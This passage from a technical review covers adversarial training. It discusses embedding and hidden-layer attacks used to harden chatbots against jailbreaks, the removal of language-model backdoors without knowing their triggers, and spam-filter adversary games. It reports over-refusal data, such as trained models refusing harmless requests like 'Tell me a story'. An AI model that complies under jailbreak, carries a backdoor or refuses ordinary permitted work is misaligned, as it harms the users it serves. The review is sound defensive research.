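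On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of a BERT model from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa's score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, with an ensemble of seven models for each task. On the harder set of questions in a school science quiz, accuracy rose from 64.44% to 65.36%. These gains are small, but Zhu and colleagues cite losses in accuracy from adversarial training on images of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

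They also weren't interested in producing actual adversarial texts, but they claimed that their adversary is "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can change embeddings in ways that no edit can. Later work used this idea to argue for using embeddings in defence.

### Training chatbots to refuse

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway, for instance by rewording the request or appending a string of tokens optimised by a search program. The attacker wants a particular kind of answer, whereas a spammer needs only an error that lets the message through. The simulated adversary therefore starts with a harmful request x and a harmful answer ŷ, and searches for the perturbation that makes ŷ most likely.

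R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, was the first adversarial training method to make chatbots more robust against a range of attacks. It uses GCG to produce its attacks as text. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, took over the training objective but replaced the text search with ten gradient steps on the prompt's embeddings. Their continuous adversarial training (CAT) minimises the average of

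−log p(y | φ(x) + δ) + log p(ŷ | φ(x) + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

Here φ(x) stands for the embeddings of the harmful request, δ for the perturbation and y for the refusal, which was always "Sorry, I can't do that". An ordinary request is written x′, and a good answer to it y′. The first term rewards refusing under attack, the second penalises the harmful answer, and the third keeps the model useful. The limit ε applies to each token's embedding separately.

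The second term can fall without limit because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate training, and that models stopped answering ordinary requests when it was pushed too low. They therefore removed almost all the reward for lowering it beyond a certain point, and trained on seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

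A second version, CAPO, does without ordinary conversations and compares the model with its original self. Writing p₀ for the original model's probabilities, CAPO computes

h = log[p(y | φ(x) + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log[p(ŷ | φ(x) + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. The trained model under attack should then favour the refusal over the harmful answer by odds about 7.4 times as high as those of the original model without an attack. Going past the target raises the loss again, so training has no reason to push refusals without limit.

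### How much cheaper the attack becomes

Xhonneux and colleagues counted forward and backward passes, and timed the updates on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), with a model of 7 billion parameters:

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack changes | text | embeddings | embeddings |
| Passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in all | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
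| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

R2D2 takes five attack steps, but each needs 513 forward passes to compare candidate tokens. At the speeds in the table, R2D2's 2,000 updates would take 36 days on one GPU, and CAT's 780 updates would take 42 minutes.

The paper's headline figure, a 299-fold reduction, compares R2D2 with CAPO; for CAT the ratio is about 708. Part of the gap arises because R2D2 also runs more updates on larger batches, so the ratio for a single attack, 128.5, better isolates the effect of attacking embeddings. Even that ratio overstates the reduction in GPU time, because a GPU can run many forward passes at once. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a related method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

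A 36-fold reduction in computation is still large, and it is the first argument for attacking embeddings. Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout, because each update changes the model and earlier attacks may no longer work. The computation needed therefore grows with both the number of examples and the number of updates. Defenders who search for text have to limit how often they do so, as R2D2 does by refreshing its attacks only every few updates, whereas those who perturb embeddings can attack every harmful example every time. Embedding attacks are also strong. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit ε, the attack broke every model, including the ones they had trained to resist it. The defender can therefore set the attack's strength by choosing ε.

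Training has stayed fast. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with CAT in 13 to 17 minutes each. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried CAPO with one attack step instead of ten on Gemma, a small model from Google. The one-step version gave similar protection against the one text attack they tested, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 2.5 points, compared with 1.4 for ten steps.

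Attacks that take little compute are useful only if training on them achieves something that simpler training does not. *SecPO* (2026) reports a case where it didn't, in defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for someone else. The adversary was given ten extra embeddings to optimise, and none of the six configurations tried on Llama-3.1-8B improved the balance between security and usefulness over training on a fixed set of text attacks. In one configuration, going from five attack steps to ten lowered the attack success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but it also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 45.2% to 25.9%, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 83.0% to 69.7%. The result concerns one model and one problem, but it shows that strengthening an embedding attack can reduce usefulness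 much more than it improves security.

### Attacks on hidden layers

An adversary can also act on the vectors in later layers. Write the network as g(f(x)), where f contains the layers up to some point and g the rest. Latent adversarial training then minimises the worst-case value of

L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

over perturbations δ of limited length. In terms of feature maps, f is a longer map than the embedding layer alone.

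In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) let the adversary maximise the loss in any way it could. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it a target, such as a harmful answer, and let it perturb four layers at once. In their tests on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each.

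Some attacks target later layers because these represent a text more abstractly. Many different wordings of a request may lead to similar hidden states, so one perturbation could stand in for many changes of wording. Sheshadri and colleagues add that ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) often seems to suppress harmful capabilities without removing them. They hoped that attacks on hidden layers would reach the underlying mechanism, and their results "support but do not yet confirm" this.

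The method is harder to set up than CAT. Casper and colleagues found it sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation. To keep the perturbations relevant, they limited each perturbed value to the range found in the current batch.

Later work extends the idea. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies it to statements from a personality questionnaire, with an adversary that pushes the model to agree with the undesirable statements. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes both the attack and the parameter updates more efficient.

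### Covering failures that nobody has found

The second argument is that attacking embeddings may help against text attacks that defenders don't know about. Developers can train only against the text attacks they have found, and there are far too many possible texts to search. The clearest example is a backdoor, where someone tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a secret phrase appears. A defender who doesn't know the phrase has almost no chance of finding it by searching text. But the phrase must work by changing the network's hidden states, so an adversary that can change those states directly may set off the same misbehaviour without the phrase.

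Casper and colleagues say that no real input produces some of the hidden states their adversary uses, because the maps between layers are generally not surjective. To prove their theorem, Brückner and Scheffer had to assume that such points don't exist, but Casper and colleagues see them as an advantage, because the adversary's extra freedom might compensate for failures that developers miss. They don't expect real attackers to reach the hidden layers, and use the perturbations as a stand-in for unexpected inputs.

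The best evidence comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who tried to remove backdoors from five language models without using the trigger phrases. They compared ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers, with the same training plus attacks on the model's hidden layers. A separate model scored the responses, giving safer ones higher scores. With the trigger present, one of the models scored −12.9 before the repair, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after training with attacks. The attacks helped with all five backdoors and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point. The researchers still had to know roughly what kind of misbehaviour to look for, since they gave the adversary examples of harmful text as its target.

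Casper and colleagues had more mixed results with an untargeted adversary. They measured the range of trade-offs each method offers between robustness and accuracy on clean data. Against unfamiliar attacks on images, training with hidden-layer attacks improved this range 68% more than training with pixel attacks. On text classification, the advantage was about 1% over embedding attacks, so this isn't evidence about training on real text. When they tried to remove backdoors from a text generator, hidden-layer attacks did better on one dataset and worse on the other. Every method they tried, including random perturbations, entrenched the backdoors further at some settings.

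Attacks on embeddings are "strictly stronger" than text attacks, to use Zhu and colleagues' phrase, only if the adversary can move embeddings anywhere. If each embedding can move only a limited distance, the ball of allowed perturbations around a prompt need not contain the text attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, each token's embedding could move by at most 5% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of average length are that close only if the angle between them is less than three degrees. Attacks that append tokens are outside a ball of any size, because perturbing existing tokens doesn't make the prompt longer. The case for attacking embeddings therefore has to be that perturbations and text attacks have similar effects further inside the network, so that resisting one helps with the other.

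Fu and Wang offer a theory of why this might work. They study a simplified language model that sees N worked examples of a linear relationship and has to predict the next answer. An attacker changes the last M examples by up to ρ each. After training with embedding perturbations of size ε, the model's worst-case error is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given matrix, a larger ε in training lowers the bound on errors from attacks on the inputs.

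But the inputs in this theory are continuous. The theorem also assumes that the embedding space has no more dimensions than the input space, so unless the matrix is degenerate, every perturbed embedding comes from some input. The theory therefore explains how robustness passes from embeddings to inputs when all perturbed embeddings are reachable, but with real tokens nearly all of them are unreachable.

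Another difficulty is that training uses only those points in the ball that the attack happens to find. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, show that earlier methods for hidden layers fit one formula:

h′ = h + λv/‖v‖

Here h is the hidden state, v is the direction of the attack, and λ is its size. Some methods search for a v that makes a fixed harmful answer more likely. Others set v without a search, using the direction from the average state for harmful requests to the average state for harmless ones, which tends to stop the model from refusing. Either way, the adversary produces one kind of failure at a time, usually plain compliance, while real jailbreaks also work through role-play, hypothetical scenarios, code or other languages.

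Chen and colleagues instead optimise several directions together, without a target answer. They measure the average shift each direction causes in a deeper layer, make these shifts the columns of a matrix, and maximise its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction have a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two at right angles have a norm of 2, so the objective rewards shifts that are large and different from each other. On three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the resulting attacks produced a wider variety of harmful answers than earlier methods. This suggests that a continuous adversary doesn't cover unknown failures automatically and needs an objective that rewards variety.

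*MixAT* (2025) instead changes the starting point of the perturbation. It rewrites the harmful request persuasively, as a human attacker might, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. The perturbed points are still not text, but they surround a real attack instead of the plain request. Adding GCG attacks as further starting points made training take eight times as much compute and improved robustness only slightly.

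### The effect on ordinary ability

As a regulariser, embedding perturbation made models better at their task. As a defence for chatbots it usually makes them somewhat worse. Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on MMLU, on MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, and on 40 harmless requests:

| Model and method | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
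| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 69.4 → 67.2 | 8.14 → 7.53 | 97.5 → 90 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 38.9 → 37.5 | 5.76 → 4.58 | 100 → 100 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100 → 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 60.3 → 56.7 | 7.28 → 5.51 | 100 → 99 |
| Llama 2-7B, CAT | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5 → 95 |

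MMLU scores fall by less than four points in every row, but conversation quality drops more. One reason is that testers often run MMLU without chat formatting, and the tendency to refuse may not show up without it. With chat formatting, Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions after CAT and none before.

A later test of answer quality was much less favourable. Fu and Wang had a language model compare each chatbot's answers with those of an older reference model. After CAT, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, Vicuna-7B's from 77% to 37% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 86% to 46%. Qwen2.5-7B's fell least, from 91% to 77%. Their variant, ER-CAT, adds a penalty that keeps the singular values of the embedding matrix close together. Compared with CAT, it raised Vicuna's win rate to 65% and Mistral's to 29%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's to 30%. They present this as a better trade-off overall, which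 is hard to reconcile with the result for Llama-3.1-8B.

Hidden-layer attacks did less harm in Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. *MixAT* includes XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, in its comparison. The original Llama-3-8B complied with 98% of them, the released hidden-layer version with 63.6%, a CAT version with 48.4% and the MixAT version with 40%.

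Models trained on text attacks also refuse harmless requests. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, Zephyr answered only 42.5% of the 40 harmless requests after training with R2D2, compared with 99% after training with CAT. Much of the over-refusal therefore seems to come from the objective and the training data, which the text and embedding methods largely share. The harmful requests in that data are mostly commands, and the models learned to react to the grammar. After R2D2, Zephyr refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?"

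## The case for letting the adversary change the raw features

A feature map makes the game solvable for the learner and lets the adversary move in small steps, but a real spammer has to send an email rather than a mapped point. Benfield and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Southampton, object to moving mapped points because the map merges different attacks and hides what the adversary did. They have built two models that don't use a map, one for spam and fake reviews and one for prices and quality scores.

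### Attacks that merge

PCA with one component maps both wordings of the account warning to 0.75, so a learner meant to prepare for the worse of the two attacks is given only one. Brückner and Scheffer's penalty for movement also leaves the adversary exactly one best point for each email. Benfield and colleagues object that this removes the pessimism from a pessimistic model, and they want to keep the adversary's options distinct.

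Merging does no harm if the filter uses only mapped points, as Brückner and Scheffer's does. The objection applies when the filter uses the words themselves and the spammer has no preference between emails that the filter scores differently, such as the two drafts with spam probabilities of 45% and 2%.

The objection that feature maps hide the adversary's changes is simpler. If the adversary works on named quantities, anyone can compare the data before and after the attack and see which quantities changed.

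### A spammer who sets word frequencies

In their 2024 model, Benfield and colleagues let the adversary control how often each word occurs, which avoids treating each word as either present or absent.

Let β be the share of generated emails that lack a certain word. To write an email, the model draws a random number v between 0 and 1 and includes the word if v is greater than β. With β = 0.7, the word appears in about 30% of emails. This rule jumps from 0 to 1 at v = β, so the model replaces it with a smooth curve:

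t(v, α, β) = (tanh(α(v − β)) + 1)/2

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, so t runs from 0 to 1. The parameter α sets how steep the curve is, and β sets where it rises.

The model makes all the random draws before the game starts and keeps them fixed. Suppose the draws for "recover" in three generated emails are 0.35, 0.62 and 0.91. With β = 0.5, the second and third emails contain the word because their draws exceed β. If the adversary raises β to 0.7, only the third does. With α = 100, the second email's value for "recover" falls gradually as β rises, from 0.98 at β = 0.60 to 0.50 at β = 0.62 and 0.02 at β = 0.64. The adversary can therefore follow a slope, even though it ends up adding or removing a whole word.

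The adversary chooses one α and one β for each word, so a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 2,000 continuous variables. If θ denotes all of these variables, the game is the same pessimistic bilevel program as before, with θ in place of the altered data X. The learner's loss F covers the real training emails and the generated ones, and the adversary's loss f is again the logistic loss with the labels swapped.

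A feature map turns words into continuous numbers, which are hard to turn back into words. This model goes from continuous numbers to words, so it needs no decoding step. The curve can still produce fractions of words, but it rarely does if it is steep. With α = 1,000, the value used at the start of training, fewer than one draw in 200 falls between 0.01 and 0.99.

The drawback is that the adversary no longer edits messages. It sets one frequency per word for all the generated emails, and each word appears independently of the others. It can make "danger" more common and "compromised" less common, but it cannot replace one with the other in a particular email. The generated bags of words are valid feature values, but many would not make a sensible message.

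The model does not limit the frequencies either. Under the logistic loss, the adversary always gains by adding words with a negative weight in the filter and removing words with a positive one. Its ideal spam campaign therefore consists of identical emails that contain every word typical of legitimate mail and no word typical of spam, although it strictly has no best response because t approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. Such a campaign would sell nothing, so this adversary is unrealistic even though it stays in the raw feature space.

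### Solving the game without a unique response

Brückner and Scheffer could replace the adversary's problem with a single equation because its cost was convex. The 2024 model has no such convexity, so Benfield and colleagues describe the best responses through the lowest loss the adversary can achieve against a given filter:

f*(w) = min_θ f(w, θ)

A response θ is a best response if f(w, θ) ≤ f*(w). This is just the definition written as an inequality, and it holds for any cost function. From it they derive conditions that a solution must satisfy, under some technical assumptions:

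∇_w F(w, θ) = 0

∇_θ F(w, θ) − λ∇_θ f(w, θ) = 0, with λ ≥ 0

∇_θ f(w, θ) = 0

∇ denotes the vector of slopes with respect to the variables in its subscript. The first condition means that no small change to the filter lowers the learner's loss. The second comes from the inner maximum and means that any small change to θ that would raise the learner's loss must also raise the adversary's. The first two conditions don't guarantee that θ is a best response, so Benfield and colleagues add the third, which requires the slopes of the adversary's own loss to be zero.

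With 1,000 words, this gives 5,000 equations in 3,001 unknowns. The Levenberg–Marquardt method looks for values that minimize the sum of the squared errors in all the equations. At each step it replaces the equations with linear approximations and solves those, with a damping term that limits the size of the step. The method converged in every experiment.

Convergence does not show that the adversary has found a good attack. The conditions depend only on slopes, and the slope can be zero at the adversary's worst move as well as its best. The steep curve also creates many places where the slopes are almost zero. If the adversary generates 30 emails, for example, the 30 draws for a word divide the range from 0 to 1 into gaps of about 0.03 on average. While β stays well inside a gap, moving it changes no email, and both losses are practically flat. The second and third conditions then hold almost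 exactly, whether or not the attack is good.

The model is supposed to preserve multiple solutions, and Benfield and colleagues prove that these exist when the adversary generates a single email. If (α, β) is a best response for a draw v, so is (−α, 2v − β). For example, when v is 0.62, the settings (100, 0.60) and (−100, 0.64) both give 0.98. Both settings produce the same email, so the learner has nothing to choose between. The proof shows that the parameters are redundant, but it does not establish whether the spammer has several distinct attacks.

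Benfield and colleagues give a better proof in their BERT paper, where the tied solutions are different vectors. If a filter scores emails by a weighted sum, the adversary can trade one feature against another without changing the score. But the learner's loss also depends only on the score, so all the tied solutions hurt the learner equally. The pessimistic assumption matters only if the adversary's loss stops changing with the score at some point, and the logistic loss never does.

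### Results on later emails and reviews

Benfield and colleagues tested the 2024 model on the same collections of emails and Amazon reviews that they later used for the BERT model, but with all 3,185,845 reviews, which run to 2014. Here too they trained on the earliest 2,000 texts and tested on the rest, year by year. They represented each text as a binary vector recording which of the 1,000 most common words in the training set it contained, excluding words such as "the" and "of". The adversary produced only spam or fake reviews, numbering 5% to 25% of those in the training set.

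They measured performance with a score called P₄:

P₄ = 4·TP·TN / (4·TP·TN + (TP + TN)(FP + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails that the filter classifies correctly, FP is the number of legitimate emails it blocks, and FN is the number of spam emails it lets through. The F-measure can be misleadingly high when most of the test emails are spam. If 80% of emails are spam, a filter that blocks everything has an F-measure of 0.89 but a P₄ of 0.

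On the emails, the new model was generally somewhat worse than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001 and better in later years. This is the pattern one would hope for, because generated spam dilutes the training data at first and becomes useful if real spam later moves in the same direction. In every year from 2003 on, the new model also beat Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 model with at least one of the seven amounts of generated data.

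The Amazon results are more mixed. From 2004 to 2006, the 2011 model did better than every version of the new one. From 2007 on, at least one version matched or beat it each year, and from 2012 to 2014 all of them beat it. The new model did no better than logistic regression in 2004 and 2005 but beat it afterwards.

"At least one of seven" is a generous standard, because someone installing a filter has to choose a version before knowing which will do best. The results can guide that choice, though. Small amounts of generated data, 5% or 7.5%, consistently gave the best results. The largest amount, 25%, was the worst for email in every year except 2003, and 20% was the worst for reviews in every year except 2004. Benfield and colleagues conclude that too much generated data gives the adversary more influence than real spammers have.

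These comparisons don't show that avoiding PCA caused the difference in results, since the 2011 game has the same solution without PCA. The two models differ in other ways that could matter more. The 2011 adversary shifts every training email and is penalized for the distance, while the 2024 adversary adds new emails and faces no penalty.

The results also depend heavily on where the numerical search begins. Benfield and colleagues got the most consistent performance by starting the adversary with the word frequencies in a random sample of training texts. (Their printed formula sets β to a word's frequency, which would make rare words common and vice versa. They presumably mean one minus the frequency.) Five different samples still produced filters of visibly different quality, as did different starting values for λ, with no clear pattern.

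They attribute this to the adversary's unlimited freedom. The flat stretches in the losses are probably another reason, since a search that starts on one tends to stay there. In practice, the starting sample may keep the generated emails close to real ones, much as a limit on movement would. That would help explain the good results, but it would also mean that the filter is trained against something other than the adversary's best response.

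### Lying about wine and houses

In their 2025 regression paper, Benfield and colleagues apply the idea to predicting a number, such as a price. They also argue explicitly that keeping the adversary's data in the original feature space aids interpretability, because one can see how far the adversary had to change each feature and so identify the prediction model's weak points.

A homeowner who understates the distance to the station would get the highest valuation by claiming to live next to it, but a surveyor would notice. A smaller lie is more plausible, so the model needs a limit on how much the adversary can change the reported distance.

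The learner predicts wᵀx, a weighted sum of the features x. The adversary wants the prediction to hit a target z, so its loss is

(wᵀx − z)²

The adversary may choose any x whose cosine similarity with the original features is at least δ. The learner minimises the sum of its average squared error on the unaltered training data and its average squared error on the m items that the adversary controls. The two averages count equally, whatever the size of m. With m = 1, a single altered bottle of wine therefore has as much weight in training as the other 3,900 or so bottles together.

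The limit borrowed from the BERT model works badly here because it ignores the length of the feature vector. The adversary can multiply all the features by the same positive number and keep a similarity of 1. If the model predicts 0.5 and the target is 0.8, multiplying everything by 1.6 hits the target under any value of δ. For a house, this would mean raising its age, latitude and distance from the station by 60% each. The limit therefore can't stop the adversary from reaching its target when the original prediction and the target are both positive, although it still affects how the adversary gets there.

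Benfield and colleagues ran the model on two datasets. One has 11 measurements, such as acidity and alcohol content, and a quality score for each of 4,898 bottles of wine. The other has six features and the sale price for each of 414 houses. They scaled all features and outcomes to between 0 and 1, trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest.

Neither dataset contains real attacks, so the experiments used simulated ones. These altered a tenth of the test items, aiming for a prediction two standard deviations above the true value. Each simulated attacker had a similarity limit chosen at random between 0.8 and 1. All the attacks targeted one fixed set of initial weights rather than the model being tested. If those weights came from ordinary regression, as they did in the BERT paper, then the attacks were tailored to ordinary regression but not to the methods it was compared with.

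The new model had the lowest errors at its best settings, with δ = 0.95 and the adversary controlling only one bottle of wine or two houses. For houses, values of m between 13 and 23 did about as well. As the adversary controlled more items, the error rose and levelled off near that of ordinary regression. Across all the methods, the plotted mean squared errors run from about 0.02 to 0.034 for wine and from 0.015 to 0.0175 for houses. Taking square roots, typical errors were between 14% and 18% of the scale for wine and between 12% and 13% for houses, so the choice of method made a modest difference for wine and a very small one for houses. The best settings are also known only from the test errors.

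Next they calculated how far the adversary had moved each feature on average:

(1/m) Σᵢ |x*ᵢⱼ − x⁰ᵢⱼ|

Here x⁰ᵢⱼ is the original value of feature j for item i, and x*ᵢⱼ is its value after the attack. They consider a feature vulnerable, and deserving of closer checking, if a small change to it is enough to fool the model, and resilient if a large change is needed. The table lists the features they single out, including those from an earlier version of the paper.

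| | Moved most ("resilient") | Moved least ("vulnerable") |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, earlier version | alcohol, volatile acidity, residual sugar | citric acid |
| Wine, November 2025 | residual sugar, pH, sulphur dioxide | chlorides |
| Houses, both versions | distance to the nearest metro station | transaction date, longitude |

The raw feature space makes this kind of statement possible. A wine inspector can act on advice to check the chlorides, but not on a report that "the adversary moved coordinate 212". However, the advice changed from citric acid in the earlier version to chlorides in the later one, so it evidently depends on details of the experiment.

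The movements are also strangely large. The chart's scale runs up to 500 for wine and 25 for houses, but a feature that lies between 0 and 1 cannot move by more than 1 and stay in that range. If the chart uses the scaled features, it shows which features the adversary changed and by how much, but the altered wines have values far outside anything that could exist or be plausibly reported. A limit based on cosine similarity would not prevent this.

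### What an attacker can get at

Benfield and colleagues mostly argue from the position of a defender who wants to understand the simulated adversary. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov made an earlier argument from the attacker's position in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). They criticised previous work, including a paper by Brückner and Scheffer, for constructing attacks on non-linear classifiers only in the feature space. They pointed out that an attacker has to supply actual data and "has no practical means to access the feature space".

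Their own attack is a poisoning attack, in which someone slips a harmful example into the training data. The classifier is an SVM with a kernel, so it works in a mapped space, but the attacker moves the example in the original input space. This is possible because the SVM uses the map only through the kernel's similarity scores. A common kernel is

k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−(γ/2)‖xᵢ − x‖²)

where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Its gradient with respect to the attacker's point x is

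γ k(xᵢ, x)(xᵢ − x)

Everything in this formula is a raw input or a similarity between raw inputs. The attacker can calculate how a small change to x will affect the trained SVM and move x accordingly, without converting a mapped point back into a raw input.

The learner can therefore use a feature map while the adversary stays in the raw feature space. This avoids unreachable points, provided that the altered input is possible. Biggio and colleagues worked with points in a plane and images of handwritten digits, where small changes make sense. Words would still need something like the tanh curve. Raw inputs also need limits. With a linear kernel, the damage grew without bound as the attack point moved away, so Biggio and colleagues confined the point to a box.

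Their argument is conclusive about what an attacker can do but weaker about training, because a defender who simulates an attack does have access to the feature space and may have good reasons to use it.

### Faster solvers and a different use for PCA

If the main reason for a map is that it makes the game solvable, better solvers should weaken the case for it. Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, present one that doesn't need the adversary to have a unique best response. It keeps two candidate responses, X and Z, and works with the expression

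F(w, X) − c[f(w, X) − f(w, Z)]

plus small terms that make the solution unique. Z moves to lower the expression, which means finding the adversary's cheapest response. X moves to raise it by hurting the learner as much as possible, but pays a penalty if it costs the adversary more than Z does. The learner then adjusts w to lower the expression. The penalty factor c grows over time, until X has to be practically as good for the adversary as Z.

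Each round of the algorithm takes one small step for X, Z and w and uses only first derivatives, while the Levenberg–Marquardt method for the 2024 model also needs second derivatives. On an artificial problem with 100 variables for each player, the algorithm reached the required accuracy in all ten runs, taking about one second on average. Two versions of an earlier gradient method took 4 and 87 seconds. Two methods based on a different reformulation succeeded in only one of ten runs.

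Cao and colleagues also applied the algorithm to spam, and there they did use PCA, but not in the way that Brückner and Scheffer did. Both the filter and the adversary work directly on a vector with 9,000 terms, weighted so that a term counts for more if it is frequent in the email and rare elsewhere. PCA appears only in the charge for movement:

λ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖²

Here x is the original email, x′ is the altered one, and φ keeps the first 100 principal components. Cao and colleagues assume that these components carry most of an email's meaning, which spammers want to preserve. Changes along the remaining components incur no penalty.

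This arrangement illustrates the first objection to feature maps. With one component, the two wordings of the account warning would carry the same penalty, and the spammer could switch between them at no extra penalty. But the filter takes the words themselves as input, so it can still score the two emails differently.

The choice of loss decides whether the spammer is indifferent between messages. Cao and colleagues tried the logistic loss and the hinge loss, which is used in SVMs. The hinge loss falls to zero once the filter puts a message clearly on the legitimate side. Beyond that point, all messages the spammer can reach without penalty are equally good for them, while the learner's loss keeps growing. The pessimistic assumption therefore matters in this game.

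The table shows the percentage of emails classified correctly, averaged over four collections, for filters trained on one of them. "No map" is the same game with the penalty based on the full distance between the word vectors, solved with an older method. Cao and colleagues left out the map so that the adversary would have a unique best response. "Ordinary" filters are trained without accounting for the adversary.

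| Trained on | Hinge: PCA charge | Hinge: no map | Hinge: ordinary | Logistic: PCA charge | Logistic: no map | Logistic: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | 85.5 | 85.1 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| TREC 2007 | 67.5 | 62.3 | 57.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 57.6 |
| Enron | 75.9 | 74.1 | 72.3 | 77.4 | 76.8 | 71.3 |
| LingSpam | 75.0 | 64.6 | 57.1 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 52.8 |

Both versions of the game beat the ordinary filters throughout. The PCA penalty made almost no difference with the logistic loss, but with the hinge loss it always helped, by 0.4 to 10.4 points. We would expect this if tied attacks matter, but the two versions also use different solvers and penalize movement by different amounts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

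These results weaken two of the computational reasons for using a feature map. A learner no longer needs one to make the adversary's best response unique, and 9,000 terms are manageable without compressing them first. The data must still vary continuously. The algorithm assumes that the adversary chooses from a convex set, so any point between two permitted emails is also permitted, even if it contains half a word. The theory also requires the adversary's cost to be convex, which rules out the 2024 word-frequency model.

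The algorithm's convergence guarantee doesn't cover the spam experiment, because it assumes that the learner's loss is concave in the adversary's data (its graph curves downwards), and the hinge and logistic losses are both convex. The algorithm evidently works on spam anyway, much as Brückner and Scheffer's filter works on words that their theorem doesn't allow for.

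## What principal component analysis discards and whether changed points can be turned back into data

How much a PCA map loses depends on how many components it keeps. If it keeps every component along which the training emails vary, a linear filter does exactly as well as on the words themselves. If it keeps only the largest few, some edits to an email don't change its mapped point, and some different edits change it in the same way. In either case, the adversary can move an email's mapped point to one that no real email maps to.

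### Three words and one component

Suppose the vocabulary is "free", "winner" and "meeting", in that order. The training set has three spam messages containing "free" and "winner", with the vector (1, 1, 0), and two legitimate messages containing only "meeting", with the vector (0, 0, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, the map is uncentred PCA, which skips the step of subtracting the average email. (The 2011 kernel map isn't centred either.) The first component is then

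v = (1, 1, 0)/√2

and it accounts for three quarters of the total squared length of the training vectors. If the map keeps only this component, an email x becomes a single number, the PCA score z = vᵀx, and its reconstruction is zv. The eight possible emails share just three scores:

| PCA score | Emails with this score | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.414 | "free winner", "free winner meeting" | (1, 1, 0) |
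| 0.707 | "free", "winner", "free meeting", "winner meeting" | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 0 | "meeting", the empty email | (0, 0, 0) |

The spam message has a score of 1.414. An adversary can lower it to 0.707, which a real spammer could do by deleting either "free" or "winner". But the reconstruction contains half of each word, which matches neither edit. Rounding doesn't help, because four emails are equally close to (0.5, 0.5, 0): the original spam, the two versions with one word deleted, and the empty email.

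This example shows all three kinds of loss. The map discards information, since adding "meeting" to the spam leaves its score at 1.414. Most points are unreachable. For example, a score of 1 reconstructs to (0.707, 0.707, 0), which doesn't correspond to any email. A score of 0.707 is reachable, but nobody can tell from it which word the adversary deleted.

The map also distorts distances. The squared distance between two bags of words is the number of words that differ. In the mapped space, adding "meeting" covers no distance. Deleting one word from the spam covers a squared distance of 0.5 instead of 1, while deleting both covers 2, as it should. An adversary penalized by squared distance would therefore incur a penalty of 0.5 for the first deletion and another 1.5 for the second, instead of 1 for each. Dropping components can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it,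 so any error makes an edit look smaller than it is.

One could decode a score by searching for emails that have it, instead of using the reconstruction formula. This is easy with eight candidate emails, but with thousands of words, finding a set whose weights add up to the score is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. The search may also return several emails, as it does here.

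### Keeping every component

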